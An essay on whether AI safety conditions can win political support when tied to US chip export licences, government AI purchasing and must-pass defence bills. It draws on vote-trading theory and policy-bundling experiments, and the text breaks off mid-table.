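# Can safety conditions on AI exports and government purchases win political support?

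## What the conditions are and who must agree to them

Export controls and government purchasing let a state influence artificial intelligence without passing a general law about it. A company needs an export licence from the government to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and a contract to sell AI services to a public agency. The government can grant either one on the condition that the company does something more, such as checking who its customers are or giving officials a way to oversee the AI system it supplies.

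Whether safety conditions like these can win enough political support depends partly on linkage, the joining of two policies so that they pass or fail together. A legislator with little interest in testing AI systems might accept a testing rule in a bill that also limits China's computing power, or might vote against the whole bill because of that rule. Theories of vote trading allow for both outcomes.

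Most of the evidence comes from the United States. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), American companies control the design of advanced AI chips, partners such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the manufacturing equipment. American licensing decisions therefore affect buyers in most of the world. The US government is also a very large customer. Its defence budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, although that money is in a separate package that Congress may not pass.

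### How an export licence gets its conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for products with both civilian and military uses, AI chips among them. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on licence applications, lays down the steps:

1. The exporter applies and BIS registers the application. Within nine days BIS approves it, returns it, gives notice that it intends to refuse, or refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.
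2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days.
4. A dissenting department has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days.
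5. The next appeal, again with five days to file and 11 to decide, goes to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce. After that a department head has five days to take the case to the President.

The deadlines add up to 90 days, the regulation's overall limit. A case can run longer because the clock can stop while BIS asks the applicant for information or for agreement to proposed conditions.

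BIS can set conditions before anyone applies by writing into its regulations what every applicant must promise, as it did in January 2026 for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. During the review, a department can recommend a condition, or the committees can settle on one to reach agreement. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, which opens another round of bargaining. After issuing a licence, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. The exporter is responsible for meeting the conditions, except those directed at another party, such as the foreign buyer, which it must pass on to that party in writing.

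Even a condition that four departments have agreed to may not stay in the licence. In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that Defense Department officials named seven licences from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged five of the removals. BIS said that in three cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they covered items or uses irrelevant to the transaction. Seven is a small number compared with the 37,943 applications BIS processed in 2023, but the Defense officials found the removals only while searching old licences for precedents, so seven may not be the full count.

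Each condition also adds to somebody's workload. According to GAO, the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by about half. American exporters report longer reviews and less information about the status of their applications, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

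A customer who rents computing power over the internet receives no chip, and BIS used to advise that providers needed no licence for this service. It changed course in November 2026 with a new rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling that BIS set in its January rule. The new rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such customers.

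### How a government contract gets its terms

Many of the terms in federal contracts are standard clauses from acquisition regulations. A contracting officer, the official who can bind the agency to a contract, puts the relevant clauses into the solicitation, which invites companies to make offers. A company can accept the terms, try to negotiate them, or choose not to bid. Once the agency awards the contract, the clauses bind the winner, and some require it to impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

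Congress can order agencies to put a safety term in their contracts, or an agency can add one by amending its acquisition regulation after taking public comments. An agency can act faster with a class deviation, which is permission to depart from the standing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, used a class deviation on 19 October 2026 for a clause on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the clause applies to new solicitations from that date and that contracting officers may add it to earlier solicitations and existing contracts. For the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order, GSA will update the solicitations and modify the contracts in bulk. Formal rulemaking, with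 a public comment period, comes afterwards.

A safety clause in a government purchase contract needs the seller's agreement but not a vote in the legislature. A seller that refuses the clause loses the government's business but can still sell to everyone else, whereas a chipmaker that refuses an export licence condition loses the foreign sale. The federal government's leverage over a seller therefore depends on how much the seller wants its business.

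### Diversion conditions and model-safety conditions

A diversion condition is meant to keep chips or computing access from barred users. One example is location verification, which checks that an exported chip is still where it is allowed to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require it. Another example is customer screening, or KYC ("know your customer"), in which a seller or cloud provider checks who its customer is and what the customer will do. A model-safety condition requires someone to test, restrain or monitor the AI system itself, or to oversee its use.

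The January rule on the H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), supplies the export example.

| What the government controls | Diversion condition | Model-safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent remote use by barred parties (BIS) | Hypothetical: the buyer must test the models it trains on the chips for dangerous abilities |
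| Cloud access | Suppliers need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (National Law Review) | Hypothetical: the provider must refuse a very large training run unless the developer has a safety-testing plan |
| Government purchasing | Closest case: the contractor must disclose whether a foreign government had the model modified (MeriTalk) | The system must give the government means of human oversight, intervention and traceability (MeriTalk) |

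The purchasing example of a diversion condition fits loosely, because the government itself is the user and the worry is foreign influence over the product. The hypothetical entries have no counterpart in the January rule. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes what an exporter must certify about the chip's performance, the supply left for American customers, and the identity and security of the users. One item requires buyers that offer AI as a service to commit not to transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without disclosing it. This also governs who gets something and does not address how the model behaves.

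Both kinds of condition aim to prevent harm from AI, and politicians and officials use "safety" and "security" for both, which can mislead. A diversion condition guards against a hostile user, while a model-safety condition guards against failures or misuse of the system, whoever owns it. In its press statement on the January rule, BIS announced independent testing of each product's "performance and security", which sounds much like what AI safety researchers ask for. Under the text of the rule, the laboratory confirms processing performance, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, which establishes that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims.

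The distinction between restricting chip exports and requiring safety tests matters when counting support, because the costs fall on different companies. Restrictions on chip sales to China hurt chipmakers and may help American AI developers, whose Chinese competitors need the hardware. Khawam notes this split and cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as a fierce critic of selling chips to China. Mandatory testing would burden the developers instead. A lopsided vote to restrict chip exports is therefore weak evidence that the same legislators would vote for testing rules, and counting both as support for "AI safety" will overstate the support for testing.

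### Votes, and the annual defence bill

Support comes in three forms here: votes in a legislature, consent from officials and affected companies, and approval among the public.

A bill in the United States normally starts in a committee of the House or the Senate, whose members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chamber then debates and votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 members to agree to end debate, so a minority can block them. Both chambers must pass the same text. If their versions differ, negotiators work out a compromise, and each chamber votes again. The President can then sign the bill into law or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

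Few bills get through all of this alone. One on export licensing did in 2025, but according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, it only requires the Commerce Department to send licensing data to two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and places no requirements on exporters. Sponsors of more demanding measures look for a must-pass bill, one that legislators feel bound to enact each year. This is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. A measure on another subject attached to such a bill is called a rider. Congress gave export licensing its present legal basis this way when it enacted the Export Control Reform Act, the main source of BIS's powers, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The licensing rules and procedures are older, and the Act, as GAO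 notes, gave them fresh authority.

The defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 shows the stages at which a rider can be added or lost. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee considered about 70 members' amendments in a 14-hour session and approved its text by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. That text included a modest model-safety measure, a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The Senate committee approved a separate version behind closed doors by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The full House passed its bill in July by 219 to 206 with the incident programme still in it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports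 that the Senate had already failed to open debate, by a vote of 50 to 46. The Democrats who blocked debate did so for reasons unrelated to AI; they objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending.

So disputes over a bill also affect any rider attached to it. In mid-November the NDAA was still unfinished, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected negotiators to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Bills lapse if they have not become law when a Congress ends in January, and their sponsors must start again.

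A measure can also be dropped in the final negotiation after winning a vote. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, passed the Senate. Khawam reports that it was then dropped from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

### Consent and public approval

Officials and companies can defeat a measure that has enough votes to pass. Political scientists call anyone whose agreement is necessary a veto player, and the President is the most obvious one. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to China and other rivals. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Nvidia's chief executive both opposed it. The bill borrows its procedure from the law on arms sales, and Khawam reports that none of the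 roughly 300 resolutions to stop a sale under that law succeeded.

BIS put the January rule on the H200 into force without a vote in Congress. It also held no public comment period, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the licensing terms. The foreign buyer's government also has a say, as Beijing showed when it told Chinese companies to pause their orders.

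Officials may not agree among themselves either. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access to chips, which passed the House in January 2026 but had not become law by November. BIS then issued its rule on remote access anyway. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. When a department agrees to a condition, it matters which officials agreed and whether they include those who must enforce it.

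Public approval has the weakest formal role. Citizens can comment on some proposed rules, but no step in licensing or contracting requires majority support, and committee chairs do not have to schedule a vote on a condition because it polls well. A condition can therefore stay popular for years without being adopted. Most people had probably never heard of any of BIS's licence conditions when they took effect. Approval matters indirectly, through elections and politicians' guesses about what voters will reward, and those guesses are hardest to make on technical subjects such as the resale of computing power.

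## Why combining two policies can gain or lose votes

When a measure lacks the votes to pass, its supporters can try to trade for them. Each side votes for something it mildly dislikes in return for something it badly wants. Political scientists call this vote trading or logrolling. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*.

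In a majority vote, someone who strongly opposes a measure has the same say as someone who slightly favors it. If the opponent could win the supporter's vote by conceding something on another issue, both would be better off. Such trading changes the result only when the minority cares so much more about the measure than the majority does that it will give up enough votes on other issues to win over some of the majority.

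Buchanan and Tullock imagine a township of 100 farmers. Four or five farmers depend on each local road, but everyone pays for repairs through a property tax. If the township votes on each repair separately, every repair loses, because most farmers would be paying for a road they do not need. Once farmers on different roads promise to vote for each other's repairs, the roads get repaired.

Such promises are hard to make in a referendum, where nobody can see how anyone else voted. Legislators vote openly on a long series of measures, so they can check whether a colleague kept a bargain. They can also put both halves of the bargain into one bill, which *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021) classes as an implicit vote trade.

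### An example with 100 votes

Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Forty care most about security, 25 about AI safety and 35 about the technology industry. One proposal would tighten controls on chip exports. Another would require developers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities. The invented numbers below show how much a member of each group values each proposal, compared with leaving the law unchanged.

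| Group | Votes | Chip controls | Mandatory testing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-minded | 40 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Safety-minded | 25 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Industry-minded | 35 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Members vote for any bill they value above zero. Chip controls alone get 40 votes and testing alone gets 25, so each fails. A bill containing both passes with 65. In the US Senate, 65 votes would be enough to end debate, though not to override a veto.

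The security-minded members support the combined bill only if they lose less from testing than the 3 they gain from chip controls. If they lose 4 from testing instead of 1, the combined bill is worth −1 to them, and only the 25 safety-minded members vote for it.

Safety advocates who already support chip controls for their own reasons are in a weak position to demand testing in return. If the safety-minded in the original example mildly favoured chip controls, at +1, chip controls would pass alone with 65 votes. The security-minded would then have no reason to bargain, because adding testing would only reduce their gain from 3 to 2. The safety-minded could threaten to vote against chip controls unless the bill included testing, but the others might not believe them, because they would lose the +1 by carrying out the threat.

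Whoever drafts the combined policy can influence which group gains more from it, and the same arithmetic shows how far they can weaken a testing rule. With the original numbers, the safety-minded lose 1 each from chip controls, so they will support the package if the testing rule is worth more than 1 to them. If the rule's benefits and costs shrink in proportion, drafters can cut it to just over a third of its original strength and still get 65 votes. The security-minded then gain almost 2.7 each, while the safety-minded gain almost nothing.

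This assumes that a package's value to a voter is the sum of its parts, which may be wrong. Adding a testing rule to a bill on chip controls might make a voter like the controls less, because the bill now looks like an attack on technology, or more, because it seems thorough. Survey experiments on policy packages can measure such effects.

### How a winning bundle comes apart

Suppose a member moves to strike testing from the bill before the final vote. The security-minded prefer chip controls alone, which give them 3 instead of 2. The industry-minded also prefer one burden to two. The motion passes 75 to 25, and the remaining chip controls then fail 60 to 40.

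Vote trading has this weakness whatever numbers the example uses. Koehler (1975) proved in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that the preferences needed for vote trading are the same as those that produce a cyclical majority, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. In the example, majorities prefer the bundle to no bill, no bill to chip controls alone, and chip controls alone to the bundle.

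Security-minded members can save the bundle by voting against an amendment they like, if they foresee that the stripped-down bill would fail. That takes discipline, and a member may later have to explain to voters why she opposed a simpler bill. A procedural rule that bars amendments is more reliable.

The industry-minded can also counter by offering to vote for chip controls alone if the security-minded abandon testing. Both groups would do better than under the bundle. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar move in their township, where the 49 farmers left out of a winning coalition win over two of its 51 members by promising them very good roads, though the new majority is just as easy to break. In the legislature, the security-minded have reason to distrust the offer, because once testing is gone, the industry-minded would gain by voting down chip controls too.

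Theorists disagree about how general this instability is. In a note to *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams report a proof by R. E. Park that there is generally no stable outcome when a majority can gain by trading votes. They add that the sociologist James Coleman thought Park's assumptions were unrealistically restrictive.

If the two measures are separate bills, the order of votes also matters. Suppose the safety-minded first vote for chip controls, as agreed, and the controls pass. When the testing bill comes up, the security-minded already have their 3 points and would lose 1 by supporting it as promised. If they break that promise, the safety-minded end up at −1, worse off than if they had never made a deal.

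Putting both policies in a single bill prevents this betrayal on the day of the vote, but not afterwards. An agency might finish the chip rules in months and leave the testing rules unfinished for years, or Congress might fund enforcement of only the chip rules. Legislators who expect to need each other again have some reason to object to this, but the officials who carry out the law were not part of the bargain.

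### Who pays for the bargain

Even when vote trading works, it may not serve the public. Riker and Brams argue that it benefits the traders but can harm everyone else. They conclude that occasional trading is probably good for society, but systematic trading can leave every member worse off.

In the 100-vote example, the bundle gives its 65 supporters a total of 130 points and takes 140 from the 35 industry-minded members. If it makes sense to add points across people, which is debatable, the bundle, which passes, does slight net harm, a loss of 10 points. Chip controls alone would produce a net gain of 25 points, but they would not pass.

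Vote trading can leave everyone worse off, as an example with three legislators shows. Each sponsors a project worth +3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the other two. Any two can trade votes to pass both their projects, gaining 1 each while the third loses 4. If the deals overlap so that all three projects pass, each legislator gains 3 and loses 4, for a net loss of 1. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in their reply to Riker and Brams, found that this paradox can arise even when a measure needs everyone's consent.

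Riker and Brams had in mind a case that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described in 1935. Congress had set out to protect a few deserving industries with a tariff, but ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer made sense. Export licences could have a similar problem. If each department and each committee chair adds a favourite condition, the licence may become so burdensome that the sale never happens and none of the conditions has any effect.

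The losers also have a strong motive to fight back. In the 100-vote example, each industry-minded member loses twice as much as any supporter gains. Companies in that position can spend heavily on lobbying after the vote, or focus their lobbying on a single veto player such as the President.

### Linkage in negotiations

Governments link issues in negotiations with each other for two reasons. One is to use power, as when a country with a strong position on one issue uses it to extract concessions on another. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) describes most of the well-known linkage proposals as attempts of this kind. The paper draws attention to the second reason, exchange, in which combining issues allows agreements that benefit both sides.

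A foreign buyer might accept location checks as a condition of an export licence because they reassure Washington and secure a steady supply of chips, which makes the condition an exchange. It might instead accept them only because it has no other supplier, in which case it is likely to cooperate only until it finds one.

Adding an issue can also destroy a deal. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined international cases and found that adding or subtracting issues can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that all parties prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or eliminate it. Suppose a buyer's government values chips at 5 and location checks at −2. It accepts a sale with those checks because the package is worth 3. If Washington also demands model testing, which the government values at −4, the package is worth −1 and the government refuses all of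 it, including the location checks it would have accepted. Sebenius adds that complexity, transaction costs and the need for more information can upset the calculation.

Negotiators who link a settled issue to a new one can lose partners on the settled issue. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) studies countries that tie an environmental agreement to an economic one. Linkage may bring more countries into the environmental agreement, where each is tempted to let others do the work. But it may also reduce the number cooperating on the economic issue, so countries have to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. Supporters of chip controls face a similar choice when deciding whether to add model testing, since allies who would enforce the controls may not want the testing.

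### Must-pass bills and the power to write the text

The theories so far assume that groups bargain over what goes into a package. But often one person or committee writes the proposal and everyone else can only vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how much power this gives the proposer. They call the proposer the agenda setter and the result of a "no" vote the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is for voters, the more the setter can get them to accept.

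Suppose a voter's ideal school budget is $10 million and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a "no" vote leaves the budget at $6 million, she will accept any proposal up to $14 million, because both are $4 million from her ideal. If a "no" vote leaves the schools with nothing, she will accept up to $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test this in Oregon, where the budget after a "no" vote depended on what each school district had spent in 1916. They expected that, other things equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 would have larger budgets at the time they were writing.

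Most legislators do not want to be blamed for having no annual defence bill, so they may vote for one even if it carries a rider they dislike. A member votes for the bill with the rider whenever the bill's value to them, *b*, is greater than the harm they see in the rider, *r*. Suppose the defence bill alone is worth 6 to everyone. With the testing rule from the 100-vote example attached, it is worth 5 to the security-minded, 9 to the safety-minded and 4 to the industry-minded, so it passes unanimously, although testing alone would get 25 votes.

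But the bill's popularity also makes the rider easy to remove before that vote. Without the rider, the bill is still worth 6 to the safety-minded, so they will vote for it. Leaders who dislike the rider therefore lose no votes by dropping it, and a member who moves to strike it will find 75 supporters. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage.

A rider's supporters have more bargaining power when the main bill would struggle to pass without them. If the defence bill in the example were instead worth 4 to the security-minded and −1 to everyone else, it would have 40 votes without the testing rule and 65 with it, so its leaders would have to keep the rule. But a bill this divisive may well fail, and the rule would fail with it. Supporters therefore have to choose between a bill that is likely to pass without their help and one that needs their help but is more likely to fail.

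Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out vote trading and assumes that the agenda setter knows exactly what voters want. They warned that legislatures offer more chances than referendums to form coalitions and propose alternatives. In Congress, committee chairs, party leaders and the negotiators of the final text share the power to set the agenda, so a rider may have to satisfy several of them in turn.

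The model fits a licensing office fairly well. BIS can impose heavier conditions on an exporter the more that exporter would lose without the sale. The same applies to a company bidding for a government contract.

### Moral and commercial partners

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes a coalition whose partners don't need to trade support, because both want the same rule. His example is American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close.

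In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both partners. The moral partner gives politicians a respectable public reason to act, and the commercial partner provides money and organisation. The moral partner also monitors enforcement, so the commercial partner doesn't have to.

Groups that support the same law can want different things from its details. Bootleggers wanted to stop legal alcohol sales on Sundays, but they didn't want people to stop drinking. Yandle's best example from the 1970s is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made new coal-fired power stations install expensive scrubbers to clean their exhaust whether or not they burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States preferred this requirement and were delighted with the law, as were most environmental groups. Western miners, who had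 cleaner coal to sell, lost much of their advantage, and in some cases the law didn't help people who wanted clean air either.

Chip controls could attract such a coalition. American AI developers may gain if Chinese rivals cannot get hardware, and safety advocates may want fewer actors training powerful systems, so neither group has to make concessions to the other. As in the version of the 100-vote example where the safety-minded already like chip controls, the result is chip controls without testing. A testing rule would need its own commercial partner. Companies that sell testing services are obvious candidates, and large developers might support a standard that they already meet and smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Such partners would probably push for a particular test and care less about whether it catches dangerous behaviour.

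Commercial support can also disappear. Yandle lists changes in technology, population and costs that can turn companies against rules they once wanted. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), for instance, had less use for its protected telephone monopoly once microwave and satellite technology opened more profitable fields that regulation kept it out of. New information can also show voters, taxpayers or consumers that a rule hurts them more than it helps them. If Chinese companies learned to make equally good chips, export limits would be worth less to the American developers who now benefit from them, and any testing rule that depended on those developers' support would be in danger too.

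The moral argument has to suit the government of the day. A 2018 working paper on bootleggers and Baptists, subtitled *The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist*, draws on service under several administrations. It concludes that the moral arguments that succeed vary dramatically from one to another. An angry public can also defeat a rule that both bootleggers and Baptists like. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objects that Yandle's original account leaves out voters, though he mentions them in passing.

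Officials have preferences of their own. Yandle came to believe that regulators try to limit the burdens on themselves, including the consequences of making mistakes and the work of enforcing complicated rules, and so are drawn to simple requirements. An official can act on the result of a chip location check, while judging whether an AI system is safe enough takes expertise and leaves more room for error. BIS's workload has grown faster than its staff, so it would probably prefer the location check.

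### Conditions to test against the evidence

If a package containing a safety requirement passes, this does not prove that combining the two policies helped, because the requirement might have passed alone. The best evidence compares support for the same requirement with and without the accompanying goal. Where no such comparison exists, researchers can still use the record of amendments, deletions and enforcement to judge which part of the theory fits.

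| Condition | Linkage should help when | Linkage should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Missing votes | The partner goal cannot pass alone and safety supporters hold the votes it needs | The partner goal already has a majority |
| Acceptable cost | The partner's supporters lose less from the safety requirement than they gain from their own goal | They abandon the whole package once sponsors add the requirement |
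| Credible refusal | Safety supporters will vote against the partner goal if it comes without their requirement | They will vote for it anyway |
| Protection from removal | The people who write the final text want the requirement or need its supporters | Members can strike it, or leaders can drop it, and the bill still passes |
| Limited dilution | The final text still makes someone test, restrain, monitor or oversee an AI system | Only a study, a voluntary standard or a diversion condition remains |
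| A lasting partner | The partner keeps benefiting as technology and prices change | Opponents offer the partner a better deal, or it no longer needs the rule |
| Kept promises | Both halves have deadlines, money and an agency willing to enforce them | Officials enforce the partner's half and neglect the other |

When BIS or a purchasing agency sets a condition without a vote in Congress, it doesn't need to win over more legislators. The condition depends instead on whether the company will accept the terms and whether the agency will insist on them. The terms can still be weakened and promises broken, and outsiders may find this harder to detect because there is no public vote to compare with the final terms.

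## Experiments on policy packages in climate and trade

The 100-vote example assumed that a package is worth the sum of its parts to each voter. Researchers can check this by showing people packages with randomly chosen contents and comparing their answers. Much of this work concerns climate policy, because campaigners for the Green New Deal in the United States hoped that combining emissions cuts with jobs, housing and healthcare would win over people who don't think of themselves as environmentalists.

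A policy package can be popular for two reasons. People may choose it because they like the added policy, or they may value the two policies more together than separately, perhaps because one makes up for a harm the other does. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to pass the package. But joining a testing rule to chip controls would make the testing rule itself more attractive only in the second case.

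### How a conjoint experiment works

In a typical conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages whose features a computer has picked at random. In real politics, a bill with chip controls might also have a popular sponsor and a low cost, and nobody could tell which of these persuaded a voter. With random assignment, packages that include chip controls have, on average, the same sponsors and costs as packages that don't. If respondents choose the packages with chip controls more often, the controls are the reason. The difference in how often respondents choose the two kinds of package is called the average marginal component effect.

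Suppose every package funds AI research, and some also contain mandatory testing, chip controls or both. The invented figures below show how often respondents choose each kind of package in three possible scenarios.

| Added to research funding | Parts add up | Combination bonus | Combination penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 42% | 36% |
| Testing | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| Chip controls | 53% | 50% | 56% |
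| Both | 61% | 64% | 58% |

In the first world, respondents choose packages with chip controls 57% of the time (the average of 53 and 61) and packages without them 43% of the time (the average of 39 and 47). The effect of chip controls is therefore 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives 8 points for testing.

The other two worlds produce the same average effects, 14 and 8. But in the bonus world, testing adds only 2 points to a package without chip controls and 14 points to a package with them, and in the penalty world these two numbers are reversed. A researcher who reports only the average effects cannot tell these worlds apart. She has to measure the effect of testing separately with and without chip controls, which statisticians call a test for an interaction.

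Each column averages 50% because respondents must pick one package from every pair. A feature can therefore raise a package's share of choices even among people who would vote against both packages.

### Climate policy with jobs, housing and wages

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019 for *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020). Each respondent chose one climate package from each of three pairs, giving 14,856 packages to analyse. The packages varied in their economic programme, social programme, carbon tax, rise in household energy bills, annual government spending and sponsors' party.

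| Feature | Compared with | Effect (percentage points) | Differences by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No economic programme | +12 | More popular with Democrats; no clear loss among Republicans |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | No economic programme | +10 | Same |
| Retraining fossil-fuel workers | No economic programme | +6 | Same |
| Affordable housing | No social programme | +11 | Republicans indifferent |
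| $15 minimum wage | No social programme | +9 | Republicans indifferent |
| Free college tuition | No social programme | +8 | Democrats gained, Republicans lost |
| Government health insurance | No social programme | +7 | Democrats gained, Republicans lost |
| Energy bills up $35 a month | Up $10 a month | −12 | Little difference |
| Energy bills up $55 a month | Up $10 a month | −21 | Little difference |

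Every social and economic programme in the experiment made the package more popular overall. But free tuition and government health insurance raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, which is a drawback for a sponsor who needs votes from both parties. Higher costs could also cancel the gains. If the effects are additive, a package with a job guarantee and a $35 rise in bills is no more popular than one with no job guarantee and a rise of at most $10.

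The carbon tax itself added 4 to 6 points, which is surprising for a policy that has provoked a backlash in several countries. One likely reason is that the packages listed household costs separately. The experiment therefore compared packages with and without the tax at the same household cost, although a real carbon tax would raise that cost. An experiment on AI rules that lists cost separately could overstate support for a testing requirement in the same way.

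Bergquist and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same people, on the details of climate policy. A requirement for clean electricity raised support by 10 or 11 points, about as much as the most popular partner policies had in the first experiment. Closing coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans, while a requirement to eliminate petrol cars lowered support in both parties. Choosing a better version of the main policy may therefore raise support for a package as much as adding a partner policy, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments had different baselines.

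The statistical model behind these results adds up the effects of separate features and includes no interactions between them. It can show that people like job guarantees and will accept a climate package to get one, but not whether the guarantee improved anyone's opinion of climate policy.

### The search for a combination bonus

A Swiss experiment did test for interactions. In *Can policy-packaging increase public support for costly policies?*, Wicki, Huber and Bernauer (2020) asked 2,034 Swiss citizens about packages to reduce vehicle emissions. Four measures targeted emissions directly: stricter energy labels, a ban on registering high-emission cars, road pricing and a car tax linked to emissions. Three others were meant to make these easier to accept: an information campaign, a test phase and the involvement of experts. Each respondent saw five pairs of packages, chose one from each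 pair and rated every package from 1 to 7.

Packages with none of the three supporting measures were predicted to be chosen less than half the time. Adding all three made packages substantially more popular, though road pricing remained the least popular of the main measures. The researchers expected the supporting measures to help most with road pricing and the car tax, whose costs are the most visible, but found no significant difference. The information campaign and the test phase seem to have been popular in themselves and to have done little to reduce people's dislike of paying to drive.

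The Swiss result suggests that a testing rule could gain some support if it began with a trial period or if independent experts ran it. But these features change how the government introduces a rule, which is a much smaller step than joining the rule to a separate goal such as limiting China's computing power.

Wicki and colleagues also review earlier research, including a survey of Swedish car owners on policy packages. Adding better public transport to a higher fuel tax raised support by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, and adding subsidies for renewable fuel raised it by 1.32. But the car owners liked these benefits less when they came with the tax. Chip controls could lose support in the same way if someone adds a testing rule to the bill.

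*Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion* (Milkman, Mazza and colleagues, 2012) makes the clearest claim that combining policies can itself add support. Because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), the paper proposes combining related bills so that the gains from one offset the losses from another. In its first study, bundling raised support for bills with both costs and benefits, and people valued the bundle more than the sum of its parts.

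Suppose, for example, that people feel losses twice as strongly as gains. One bill adds 3 units of jobs and takes away 2 units of parkland, so it feels like 3 − 4 = −1. A second bill adds 3 units of parkland and takes away 2 units of jobs, which also feels like −1. People reject both. Together, the bills add 1 unit each of jobs and parkland with no loss, so the bundle feels like +2.

Pairing bills in this way depends on each one giving back what the other takes. Chip export controls and mandatory testing don't obviously do this. Testing takes AI developers' time and money, and although they may welcome weaker Chinese competition, it doesn't give them back the time. It would come closer to require testing before the government buys a system and speed up purchasing for systems that pass, because the faster purchasing would make up for the time spent on testing.

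### Bundles that lost support

Adding a policy that other people like can also fail to raise support at all, as Marshall, Anderson and colleagues found in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024). They recruited 2,521 American adults in August and September 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. One group rated four policies to cut carbon emissions on their own. The other groups rated the same policies combined with economic redistribution, a social justice measure, a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or upgrades to roads, bridges and railways.

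This design was simpler than a conjoint experiment. Respondents judged one pair of policies at a time, with no rival package, on a scale from strong opposition (0) to strong support (1). The columns for liberals and conservatives below exclude respondents who described themselves as only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Added policy | Change in average support | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
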